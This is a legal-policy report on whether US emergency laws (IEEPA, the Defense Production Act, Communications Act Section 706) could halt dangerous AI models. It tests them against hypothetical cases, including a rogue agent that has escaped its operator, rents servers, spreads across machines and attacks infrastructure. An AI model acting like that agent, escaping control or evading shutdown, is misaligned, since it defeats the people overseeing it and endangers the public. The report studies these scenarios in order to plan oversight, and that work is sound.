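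In its tariff ruling, the Supreme Court found by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include the power to tax them. But Roberts distinguished tariffs from the other actions the act lists, and gave "blocking imports" and "prohibiting transactions" as examples of what presidents may do. A halt order is a prohibition, so it belongs with the permitted actions.

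Justice Brett Kavanaugh objected in dissent that the result made little sense because a president could block all imports from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. The power to block imports that he described would help someone trying to stop a Chinese AI service.

A developer could also bring a wider challenge under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before courts accept a claim of extraordinary power. Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, and he treated the lack of any earlier IEEPA tariffs as evidence against the claim. No president has used IEEPA to switch off an American company's product for American customers either. But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts's major questions analysis, so a developer could not count on five votes for it. The three liberal justices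 reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the text, and the three dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

The case also shows that an emergency measure can stay in force after courts rule against it. The lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court decided (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A developer challenging a halt order could likewise win in every court and still have its model offline until the final ruling.

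### Communications, information and the 2020 app bans

IEEPA does not let a president regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that do not transfer anything of value, or the import or export of information and informational materials in any format. Lawyers call the second exemption the Berman Amendment. Congress added it in 1988, after officials had seized magazines and books from embargoed countries and the Treasury had restricted payments for informational materials from Cuba. Congress broadened it in 1994 to include newer media such as CD-ROMs.

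The exemptions decided the TikTok cases. On August 6, 2020, Trump declared that the app's Chinese ownership could give Beijing access to Americans' data and a channel for propaganda. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) sets out what Commerce did about it. On September 18 the department prohibited five kinds of transaction:

1. distributing or updating the app through an app store
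2. hosting it on servers
3. speeding up its delivery through a content delivery network, which stores copies of material close to users
4. carrying its internet traffic under a direct arrangement
5. using its code or services in other software in the United States

The first TikTok ban was due to start at 11:59 p.m. on September 27 and the other four on November 12. Commerce aimed them at the businesses that kept TikTok running, not at its 100 million American users. Officials could use almost the same bans against a foreign AI service, which would also need American companies for much of this work.

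TikTok sued the day Commerce published the list. Judge Carl Nichols heard arguments on September 27 and blocked the app-store ban hours before it was due to start. Law Commentary's *Federal Judge Blocks TikTok Ban* quotes his reasoning that TikTok, like a news wire, was "primarily a conduit" of informational materials. He found that IEEPA could not be used this way even if the security concerns were sound, and Lawfare noted that he did not second-guess those concerns.

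A group of TikTok users won a broader injunction in Pennsylvania on October 30. The government argued that it had regulated only business-to-business transactions. ASIL Insights (2021) reports that Judge Wendy Beetlestone focused instead on the effect, which was that Americans would no longer be able to exchange material on the app. Because the act included the word "indirectly", that effect was enough to justify the injunction. Nichols blocked all five bans in December. According to *Another Court Loss for President's TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*, he also found that Commerce had probably broken administrative law by failing to consider workable alternatives to a ban.

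#### Are a model's answers informational materials?

No court has decided whether the exemption covers an AI system's answers. The customer that sued over the June order argued that Fable's answers are exempt, and Harvard Law Review considers the argument plausible. If someone in Canada asks an American chatbot to explain a tax rule, the reply reads much like a page from a book, which the exemption clearly covers.

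One possible government response relies on an old Treasury position that the exemption does not protect materials "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Congress broadened the exemption in 1994 partly in response to that position, according to *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, but did not clearly settle whether it covers material made to order. A chatbot's answer does not exist until the customer asks for it, whereas TikTok mostly passed along videos its users had already made. A judge might therefore see a model as closer to a consultant than a news wire, and sanctions often cover consulting services.

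The government could also point out that the exemption does not cover certain exports that other laws control to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. That could help the government act against a model that gives out weapons instructions, but the extent of this exclusion is uncertain because the act still refers to export-control provisions that Congress repealed in 2018.

The government's case is strongest against AI agents, because an agent that breaks into a network or moves money is doing something other than exchanging information. Officials could forbid those uses and leave ordinary chat alone. A full halt would also stop ordinary chat, such as answers to tax questions, and by Beetlestone's reasoning a court would have to consider that effect. An order that stops the whole system is therefore the most open to challenge under the exemption.

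Officials would find it difficult to avoid both legal problems with Chinese models, because avoiding one tends to raise the other. If the model runs on a server in China, the developer's foreign interest is obvious, but each answer is an import of information and may be exempt. If an American company downloads the weights and runs them in Virginia for American customers, no answer crosses a border, so the exemption has little to apply to, but the foreign developer may have almost no interest left in the copy.

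#### WeChat and the First Amendment

In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the WeChat ban on constitutional grounds on September 19, the day before it was due to take effect. Judge Laurel Beeler accepted that the government's interest in national security was significant, but she found little evidence that a complete ban would serve it and thought the ban burdened far more speech than necessary. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *WeChat Executive Order Enjoined Because (Of Course) It's Unconstitutional* quotes her example of a narrower measure, keeping WeChat off government devices, as Australia had done.

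Part of Beeler's reasoning would apply less strongly to AI. She relied on WeChat's users having no real substitute, since many of them used it to reach relatives in China. Someone who loses one chatbot can usually switch to another. A ban on a foreign app can also survive a First Amendment challenge. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. But that ban rested on a new statute, which Congress passed after attempts to ban the app under emergency powers had failed.

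### The supply-chain rules and Kaspersky

The 2019 emergency led to a more durable way of banning technology. In Executive Order 13873, Trump declared that foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in American information technology and communications. He gave the secretary of commerce power to prohibit dealings in technology supplied by companies under an adversary's control or jurisdiction. In 2021, Commerce issued rules that made this a standing procedure. Its list of adversaries includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

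The rules let the secretary act against a transaction after finding that it poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Before making a final decision, the secretary consults other departments, sends the company a preliminary decision and gives it 30 days to respond. The president does not need to declare a new emergency each time. The procedure creates a record showing that officials heard the company and considered its proposals for reducing the risk, which the government did not have in the first TikTok case.

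Commerce first used the procedure to ban a company's products in 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. It announced the ban on June 20 after a long investigation. Kaspersky had to stop selling to new US customers by July 20 and stop sending software updates by September 29, about 100 days after the announcement. Existing users could keep using the software at their own risk, without legal penalty.

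Kaspersky's software was relatively easy to ban gradually. Antivirus software becomes less useful every day it goes without updates, so Commerce could leave installed copies alone and wait for people to replace them. A downloaded AI model keeps working just as well without updates, so a similar order against a Chinese model would stop new supply but leave existing copies fully usable.

In April 2025 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was debating whether to bar Americans from using the services of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for releasing its models' weights. Commerce had already told its staff to keep DeepSeek off government devices, the kind of narrower step Beeler had suggested for WeChat. Through 2025 Commerce had not announced a ban on any Chinese AI model under the supply-chain rules. This is weak evidence of its intentions, because a review can go on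 for months before the public hears of it.

The rules are of little use against an American model. Harvard Law Review notes that Trump's order was meant for imports, and that officials must identify a foreign adversary behind the technology.

### How IEEPA applies to the three test cases

In case 1, the hosted US model whose developer disputes the danger, IEEPA might support a ban on serving foreign customers but probably not a full halt. The president could use the existing cyberattack emergency to order the developer to stop serving foreigners. As with the June order, Americans would lose access only if the developer could not tell them from foreign users.

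OFAC also has no close equivalent of Commerce's private letter, so officials would probably need a public order, which the developer could challenge in court the next day. The developer would argue that the threat is domestic, that answers to prompts are informational materials, and that the order has too little to do with anything foreign. Ball and Frazier expected courts to reject even compulsory testing as a stretched reading of IEEPA, and a complete shutdown would stretch it further. The Institute for Law & AI suggests a milder use, requiring US developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad.

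In case 2, where a small firm has lost control of its agent on rented US servers, the foreign interest is usually missing because the firm, the cloud company and the server are all American. There would be a foreign interest if the agent runs on a foreign developer's weights, a foreign hacker has taken it over, or it has started buying server time abroad. The president could then issue a single order requiring every US cloud company to stop hosting the agent, including companies that officials had not yet identified as hosts. The legal protection for good-faith compliance would be very important here, because a cloud company unsure which machines are running the agent could shut down several without fear of a lawsuit.

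Finding the machines would still be difficult. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out Biden's order. It would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and to report foreign transactions that could be used to train powerful models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Neither requirement would identify an agent that rents servers through an American company's account.

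On paper, IEEPA best fits Case 3, the foreign model whose weights anyone can download. The threat plainly comes from abroad, the developer is foreign, and if the developer is Chinese, the 2019 emergency already applies. The president could forbid American cloud companies to host the model, app stores to distribute it and websites to offer the weights for download. Because IEEPA covers "use", an order could in principle also forbid Americans to run copies they already have. The important recipients of such an order inside the United States are all companies that have lawyers and could lose assets, and most would comply at once.

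The order would face the same problems in court as the app bans. A website that offers weights from China for download is arguably importing informational material. The Institute for Law & AI says it is unclear whether the exemptions cover the transfer of weights. On the First Amendment, it says the argument for restricting weights may be stronger than for other software, because weights are instructions for a computer that no human can read. A judge who agreed might treat weights more as equipment than as speech.

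The order would have no legal force over most people outside the United States, and officials would struggle to enforce it against someone inside the country running a copy of the model at home. The list of banned transactions came six weeks after Trump's TikTok order. IEEPA does not require this delay, so the president could publish both on the same day, but anyone who had already saved the weights would still have a working model.

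## The Defense Production Act and whether a power to compel can stop

Export controls and IEEPA both depend on a foreign customer, owner or threat. The Defense Production Act (DPA) does not, so an order under it could bind an American company that serves only Americans. The president also would not have to declare an emergency first. Congress passed the Act in September 1950, during the Korean War, to speed up military production, and presidents still use it mainly to get things made. For example, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes a plan to spend up to $150 million on expanding petroleum production, storage and logistics at American refineries. An order halting an AI system would use the Act for the opposite purpose.

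### What the Act lets the president order

The Act's main powers are in section 101, set out in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. A priority order would require an AI company, like any other, to accept a government contract it is capable of performing and to perform it before its other work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* describes two ratings, DO and DX. A DX order takes priority over a DO order, and both take priority over ordinary business. Rozenshtein calls priority orders the Act's workhorse, used regularly in defense procurement, including for software.

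Section 101 also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Congress added "services" in 1991. A data center is a facility, its chips are materials, and renting time on them is a service, so the allocation power covers nearly everything a model needs to run.

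Section 705 lets the president demand information, by regulation or subpoena, to administer and enforce the Act. Officials can require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony.

The president has delegated most of these powers. Under Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012, the Commerce Department handles most industrial goods and services, but only in support of a program that the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has declared in writing to be necessary or appropriate to the national defense. Commerce, which sent the June letter to Anthropic, could therefore also send a DPA order if one of those secretaries made the declaration.

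The penalties for willfully disobeying an order under section 101 are light. The maximum is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, according to the penalty section printed after the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*. The fine would be trivial for a large AI developer, though the prison sentence would presumably worry its executives. Section 707, quoted in the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, shields companies from damages for anything that results from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

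### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has lately been renewing it for a few months at a time. These provisions lapsed at the end of September 2025. A November law revived them until January 30, 2026, and the annual defense act then extended them to September 30. A clause in a stopgap spending bill moved the date to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law on September 2. Sections 101 and 705 were therefore both in force in early December 2026 but due to expire within days.

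Another lapse would not be unusual. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years, the longer from October 1990 to August 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire, which include the liability shield but not section 101 or section 705. Under section 705's own wording, however, the power to demand information lasts two years beyond the Act. A demand made during a lapse would therefore invite a challenge.

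An order already in force when the Act expires might lapse with it. The Act preserves contracts, commitments and other obligations "entered into" before a lapse, which clearly covers an unfinished missile contract. A company ordered to keep a model switched off has not entered into anything, and its lawyers would argue that the Act therefore does not preserve the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill, H.R. 7688, that would extend the DPA to 2031 but confine its section 101 powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion as of August. The limit would probably not prevent a halt order, since a president can easily declare an emergency, but it would remove one of the DPA's advantages over IEEPA.

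### Allocation as an off switch

The best argument that the DPA can stop a system comes from Commerce's regulations. The *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, provides for directives, which are official orders requiring a company to take or refrain from certain actions. A directive takes precedence over every rated order. The current allocation rules go further. Their examples include ordering a company to stop making an item, forbidding it to use particular facilities or services, and diverting facilities or services from one purpose to another.

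Suppose officials want to stop a dangerous hosted model that runs on 10,000 of the 40,000 chips in one data center. A priority order would do little because the operator would choose which customers to displace. If the Pentagon bought computing time with a DX rating, the operator would have to make room for it, but it could keep the model running and remove a retailer's inventory system instead.

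An allocation directive could be more precise. Commerce could name the 10,000 chips, forbid the operator to use them for the model, and assign them to a national laboratory. The model would stop in that building, but the developer would still have the weights and could restart it on rented servers elsewhere, perhaps the same evening. To prevent that, Commerce would have to direct every large data center operator in the country not to run the model. That broader order would have little to do with the laboratory's need for chips.

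A training run is easier to stop this way. It may need thousands of chips working together for weeks, and a developer that loses them can't quickly find another cluster of that size. Even an order based on a real military need for the chips, with no mention of safety, could delay the run by months.

Closing an industry through allocation has a precedent. In October 1942 the War Production Board, which ran the American war economy, ordered nonessential gold mines to shut down. The wartime allocation law had nearly the same wording that Congress later used in the DPA. In 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the mine owners no compensation. But the board closed the mines to free workers and equipment for copper and other metals the war required, not because anyone thought gold was dangerous.

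If officials said they needed the chips when they really wanted to shut down the model, a judge could reject the order as a pretext. In 2019, the Supreme Court similarly refused to accept the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason appeared contrived. Officials would do better to state the danger openly and defend a halt as a use of the allocation power.

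### The limits a court would enforce

#### The national defense purpose

Any order under section 101 must promote the national defense. The Act defines that term broadly to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Stopping an AI system that is breaking into water utilities protects infrastructure in the ordinary sense of the words. The argument is weaker when the harm is only predicted. The developer could also reply that most of the definition concerns programs that need supplies, such as military and energy production, stockpiling and space. It could add that to allocate something means to share it out among uses, which an order does not do if it leaves a model with no permitted use.

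#### The civilian market

Section 101(b) raises a harder problem because it bars the president from using section 101 to control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" unless the president first finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The president must also find that defense needs cannot be met any other way without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. Congress added section 101(b) in 1952 and rewrote it in 1953 to end most of the government's control over the civilian economy.

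These findings make no sense for an AI model, because a president who wanted to remove the model as a danger would first have to find that it was essential to the national defense. The findings are easier to make for advanced chips, which may be scarce, and this is another reason officials might aim the order at the chips.

The government could try to avoid section 101(b) by arguing that an order against one company's model does not control "general distribution". That seems reasonable for a single model, but much less so for a ban on every model above some level of ability. The government could also point out that the limit refers only to a "material". Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991 but did not change section 101(b), so a hosted model, which customers use as a service, may fall outside the limit. Past practice weakens this second argument. In March 2020, before letting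 the health secretary allocate medical supplies, Trump formally found that they met the section 101(b) criteria, and his order described control of the civilian market as "including applicable services".

Commerce's rules on allocation are stricter than the statute. They reserve allocation for shortages that priority orders cannot solve, or cases where priority orders would badly disrupt normal economic activity. An allocation also should not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market, and a halt order aimed at one developer would take away its entire market for the halted model. Commerce could amend the rules, but the Act requires public notice and comment, which is slow in an emergency unless the department can justify skipping it.

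#### Thin precedent and vague text

James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government used it to ration copper and aluminum between military and civilian production. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations used the Act's broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. In each case, the government directed goods to someone who needed them. Rozenshtein quotes Baker describing the allocation wording as the kind that executive branch lawyers slip into legislation "when no one is watching".

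Rozenshtein expects courts to apply the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court discussed in the tariff case, more strictly the further an order strays from priority access to existing products. The government would have a stronger argument than it had on tariffs, because the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy. But it would still be relying on a clause about supply, for a doubtful purpose, with no history of using the Act against a dangerous product.

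The Act once contained something closer to a shutdown power. Its original Title II let the government requisition property, so officials could have taken over a data center and turned it off. Truman declined to use the Act's seizure procedure in the steel case, and Congress let the title expire in 1953. A developer could argue that Congress deliberately chose to give the government less control over private property. That would be modest evidence at best against a power to order a halt, since a company that receives such an order keeps its computers.

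### The Act's record with AI

Joe Biden applied the DPA to AI through Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. He used the information power but not section 101. Companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report their training runs, safety test results and protections for model weights to the government. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but never finalized it. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

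The reporting requirement would have helped officials who later needed to stop a model, though it could not itself be used to stop one. A halt order has to go to the right company, and the government may not know who is training a model or where. Rozenshtein thinks the requirement also made it harder for an AI company to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all. Some Republicans called the requirement overreach.

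The next administration threatened to go much further. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", which conflicted with Anthropic's limits on military use. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth did not say exactly what a DPA order would require, and the legal question depends on that.

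The Pentagon might have demanded the same Claude models without the contract restrictions. The government could argue that this was an existing product on different terms, and that the allocation clause lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that it sold no unrestricted version to anyone. Commerce's rules let a company reject a rated order for a product it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation clause favored the government in this dispute.

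Alternatively, the Pentagon might have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safeguards. That looks much more like ordering a new product, which Baker thinks the Act does not clearly allow. It would also raise the untested question of whether training a model is speech that the government cannot compel.

No DPA order became public. The Pentagon instead labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Rozenshtein found hard to reconcile with a claim that the military could not do without the company's technology.

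A halt order would also be hard to justify under the Act. The government normally uses the Act to obtain and pay for things it needs and considers essential to the national defense. Officials could make that case for forcing a company to supply a model, but not for halting one.

Part of the Pentagon's argument would be useful for safety, though. If the allocation clause lets officials remove conditions from a sale, it may also let them add conditions, such as stronger filters against hacking requests. A developer that could not meet a new condition by the deadline would have to take the model offline until it could, much as Anthropic did in June. A court might accept such a condition more readily than a ban, but the order would still have to serve the national defense.

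### The three test cases under the DPA

In case 1, where the developer of a hosted US model disputes the danger, a DPA order would cover American customers, whom the export-control letter left out, as well as foreign ones. Its legal basis is weaker, because every question about section 101(b), pretext and precedent would be open in court. Officials may get more from threatening an order than from issuing one. Baker has observed that having a possible power can be enough to get a company to negotiate, and by February 2026 other AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

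The Act is more useful in case 2, where a small firm has lost control of its agent on rented US servers. The cloud company does not want to keep the agent running and mainly needs protection from liability, which section 707 provides. Commerce could send the same directive to several cloud companies at once and use section 705 to demand records showing which machines the agent is using. The firm that owns the agent would not sue, but a bystander whose servers were shut down by mistake might.

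Officials might not need the allocation power. They could place a priority order with the cloud company to find the agent and shut it down. Large cloud companies already do this kind of work after security breaches, so they could not easily claim that they don't provide the service. Such an order would stay within the best-established part of the Act, but it would do nothing about copies of the agent on servers abroad.

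The DPA is nearly useless in Case 3, the foreign model whose weights anyone can download. Commerce could direct American data centers not to host the model, but an order against everyone who holds a copy would be an attempt to control general distribution in the civilian market. That would require the president to find that the weights were scarce, when anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

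## Wartime powers over communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 expressly allows the president to close facilities, which the DPA's text does not. Congress wrote it for radio stations and telephone lines, so an order under it would go to whoever controls an AI system's connection to the outside world. Its use does not require a foreign customer or owner. It has no expiry date, and Congress last changed its substance in 1951.

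### What each clause allows

The section appears in Title 47 of the U.S. Code under the heading "War powers of President". To help keep messages moving during a war, subsection (a) lets the president order carriers to put essential communications ahead of others, and subsection (b) lets the president use the armed forces against people who obstruct communications by force. Subsections (c) and (d) contain the shutdown powers.

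Subsection (c) covers radio. The president can use it after proclaiming that there is a war or the threat of one, a "public peril or disaster", or some other national emergency. The president may then close any radio station, have its equipment removed, or let a government department use or control it. The subsection also covers any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and could serve as a navigational aid from more than five miles away.

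Subsection (d) gives the president the same powers over "any facility or station for wire communication", but only after the president proclaims "a state or threat of war involving the United States". An ordinary national emergency is not enough. Under both subsections, the president must also judge the action necessary for national security or defense.

The wire powers end six months after the war or threat does. Congress can end them sooner by a resolution without the president's signature, though that clause is probably void under the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against legislative vetoes. The legal end of a war can come long after the fighting stops. Congress passed a law setting July 25, 1947, as the end of the Second World War for the purposes of this section, almost two years after Japan surrendered.

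The government must pay just compensation when it uses or controls a facility. The president sets the amount, and an owner who thinks it too low receives 75% and can sue for the rest. The section provides no payment for closing a facility. The owner of a closed data center would have to claim compensation under the Constitution, and the owners of gold mines closed during World War II lost that kind of claim in 1958.

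The section also gives a company that obeys less legal protection than the DPA or IEEPA does. It protects carriers from liability when they give priority to government messages, but it doesn't protect a company that breaks its contracts by shutting down. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000, and an individual risks up to a year in prison.

Only the president can make the proclamation. After that, a 2012 executive order lets the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy exercise the powers. That office was one of the two that asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June.

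### Earlier wartime seizures

In July 1918 Congress authorized the president to take over the country's telephone, telegraph, cable and radio systems for the rest of the First World War. At the end of that month Woodrow Wilson took control of every telephone and telegraph system, put the postmaster general in charge, and told the companies' managers to carry on as usual. He also took over the undersea cables.

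That authority lapsed, and when the United States entered the Second World War the president had emergency power over radio but not wires. Eleven days after Pearl Harbor, *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), a report by the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce, recommended extending the power to wires. The committee explained that the military might need a particular line at once and that there were several thousand independent telephone companies to negotiate with. It added that no agency planned a general takeover of communications. Congress enacted subsection (d) in January 1942.

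The Institute for Law & AI wrote that the radio power had never been used. That seems wrong for the war years, because the Code's notes list a December 10, 1941 order on the use and control of radio stations. But in both world wars, presidents mainly wanted working networks for the government's own use. There is much less precedent for closing a network because of what someone might send over it.

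### Whether a data center is a communications facility

An AI data center falls under subsection (d) only if it is a "facility or station for wire communication". According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1994), wire communication means sending writing, signs, signals, pictures and sounds by wire, cable or a similar connection "between the points of origin and reception". The definition also covers all "instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" incidental to the transmission, such as receiving, forwarding and delivering messages. The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) uses the same wording.

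An internet exchange, a building where networks hand traffic to one another, fits this definition easily. Forwarding signals is its whole purpose.

A data center running an AI model is harder to fit within the definition. Its owner would argue that it is a customer of the network, since messages begin and end there and the definition covers what happens in between. If receiving messages were enough, the president could close any office with a telephone. The word "incidental" is also a problem for the government, because the cables serve the computing, and a model would do the same calculations if nobody ever transmitted the result.

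The government could reply that the definition includes receipt and delivery, and that a server does both when it accepts a prompt and returns an answer. It could also argue that the 1934 and wartime wording is broad enough to cover any switching equipment, and data centers contain many switches that forward traffic. The House committee noted in 1941 that thousands of miles of wire belonged to companies in other businesses that did not offer communications to the public. It wanted the president to be able to act quickly on those wires too, so a cloud company could not avoid these powers simply because it is not a telephone company.

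A court could accept part of each argument. The committee was thinking of the wires such companies owned, and nothing in its report suggests that a president could close a factory because it had a private telephone line. By the same logic, the president could close the room where fiber-optic cables enter a data center but would have no power over the chips. Closing that room might be enough for a hosted model, because users could no longer reach it.

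The same division would apply to a cloud region, a group of nearby data centers that one company runs as a unit. Much of its equipment carries traffic for thousands of customers, and there is a strong case for treating that equipment as a communications facility. The case for including the rented processors is no stronger than for a single data center.

Officials might prefer subsection (c) because any national emergency can trigger it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that "device" could arguably cover most of the computers and servers used for AI, since they emit radiation. But the device must also be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles, which server racks are not. Congress added that requirement in 1951 because an enemy might navigate by American signals. The institute considers this use unlikely.

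Ball and Frazier dismissed the Communications Act even more quickly as a basis for compulsory model testing. Their objection has less force against a halt order, at least in wartime, because closing a network link is much closer to the statutory section's purpose than testing is.

### Calling an AI attack a threat of war

The section does not define "threat of war", and the president can proclaim one without anyone's agreement. The term would apply fairly easily if a foreign government used an AI system to attack American power grids. It would be much harder to apply to an attack that an AI system carried out on its own, because war normally requires an enemy.

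In the first hours, officials probably would not know who was behind the attack. They could proclaim a threat of war in good faith because a foreign state might be responsible. They would lose that justification if investigators traced the attack to a small American firm that had lost control of its agent. The president would then have to describe the software itself as the enemy, which no president has done.

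Officials might have a better argument if the agent were also attacking other countries. Subsection (d) requires a threat of war "involving" the United States, regardless of who makes the threat. If an agent on American servers were breaking into Chinese power stations, the Chinese government might well mistake it for an American attack, creating a real danger of war even though neither government had planned anything.

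The strongest reply is that Congress left the words "public peril or disaster" out of the wire subsection, although they were already in the radio subsection. A judge could conclude that a disaster without a war or the threat of one is not enough, however serious it is. But judges are reluctant to tell a president that there is no threat of war, so a company might do better to argue that its building is not a communications facility.

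*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which people playing the president's senior security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and work out what it meant for national security. The legal classification of a real attack would depend on a similar judgment, made quickly and with poor information.

### The "internet kill switch" dispute

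In 2010 the Senate argued about whether a president could already use Section 706 to shut down the internet. On June 10, Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a bill that would let the president order emergency measures at critical networks during a cyberattack. Critics called it an "internet kill switch". Senators had made similar proposals before, including one that would have let the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks or websites, according to CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). The Homeland Security Committee added limits to the bill and approved it unanimously on June 24, according to *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010) from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group.

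In a statement published as the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *S. 3480, The Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, Lieberman told the critics that the president already had a kill switch, to the extent that one was technically possible. He said that under Section 706 the president could "arguably take over or shut down much of the nation's communications systems" in an attack. He presented his bill as a more precise alternative to using that power. CCIA, a technology trade group, objected that the bill left the Section 706 power unchanged.

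The sponsors introduced a new version in February 2011, a few weeks after President Hosni Mubarak cut off Egypt's internet. The bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2011), would have denied every federal official the authority to shut down the internet, even under Section 706. It would also have required the least disruptive measures feasible and capped an emergency at 120 days unless Congress extended it. Civil-liberties groups still opposed it, according to Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Internet Kill Switch Legislation* (2011). Neither version became law, so Congress has not confirmed or removed a power to shut down the internet.

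Lieberman's statement is weak evidence of what the 1942 Congress meant, because he was promoting a bill and a frightening account of existing law helped his case. The narrower power in that bill would not have suited a dangerous AI system very well. It covered infrastructure whose disruption would cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or more than $25 billion in first-year losses, whereas the catastrophe from a dangerous AI model would come from leaving it running.

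### Standard Operating Procedure 303

The government also has a procedure for shutting down mobile networks without a proclamation. After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, US authorities cut mobile service in four New York tunnels without telling the carriers or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a report by the president's telecommunications advisory committee (NSTAC), says the unannounced shutdowns created disorder when people most needed their phones.

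The committee recommended a single process with verified orders, and in March 2006 the government approved Standard Operating Procedure 303. It works in four steps:

1. A state's homeland security advisor, that person's designee, or an official at the Department of Homeland Security's operations center decides that a shutdown is needed.
2. The department's National Coordinating Center checks that the request is genuine and asks a set list of questions about whether the shutdown is necessary.
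3. The center notifies the carriers in the affected area, which may be one tunnel or a whole metropolitan area.
4. When the danger has passed, a similar process restores service.

The procedure's main purpose is to stop someone from setting off a bomb by radio signal. It is voluntary, and The New American reported that carriers had agreed to comply and that there was no documented case of its use. Local officials have cut service, however. In August 2011, according to EPIC, San Francisco's transit agency turned off mobile service in four stations for three hours, which cut short a planned protest.

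EPIC asked for the text in July 2012, and the department at first replied that it could find no such document. EPIC sued, and in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2013), Judge James Boasberg ordered the department to release the text. The department had relied on an exemption for records that could endanger "any individual", but Boasberg held that the department had to identify the people at risk with some specificity.

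The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling on February 10, 2015. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015), the court found that danger to anyone near an unexploded bomb was enough to justify withholding the text. The Department of Homeland Security released a little more of the text that July, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016. The public still cannot read most of the procedure, including the full list of questions.

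The department argued for secrecy partly because criminals who learned the verification methods could impersonate officials and have networks shut down or switched back on. This argument is even stronger when the threat is an AI system, since a capable agent might be very good at such impersonation. But secrecy also prevents anyone outside the government from judging whether the questions would stop a needless shutdown.

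Standard Operating Procedure 303 covers wireless networks, so it would do little to an AI system whose servers connect by cable. It is more useful as a model of how to send companies urgent requests they can trust.

### Cutting a system off without stopping it

Closing a data center's network connection makes a hosted model unavailable to outside users, which is enough for a halt order. The model can still run inside the building, so an agent could continue any work that needed only local machines and resume the rest when the connection came back. Cutting the electricity would stop the machines, but Section 706 gives the president no power over the electricity supply.

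Shutting down a network to halt an AI system would also cut off everyone else who relies on it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that strong AI systems run across many machines and have no single off switch. Stopping one that had spread might require shutting down large parts of the internet, according to Vox. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) treats a global internet shutdown as an extreme option, alongside a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Section 706 covers only facilities within US jurisdiction, and Collins told the Senate that experts doubted that shutting down the internet was technically possible even there.

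### The three test cases under Section 706

Section 706 is a poor fit for case 1, the hosted US model whose developer disputes the danger. A disagreement about a model's hacking skills is not a threat of war, and the radio subsection does not cover the model's servers. If the country were at war, a takeover would be more precise than a closure. A government department in control of a cloud region could have the existing staff switch off one model without interrupting other customers, much as Wilson left the telephone managers in place. The government would have to pay compensation and persuade a court that the whole region is a communications facility.

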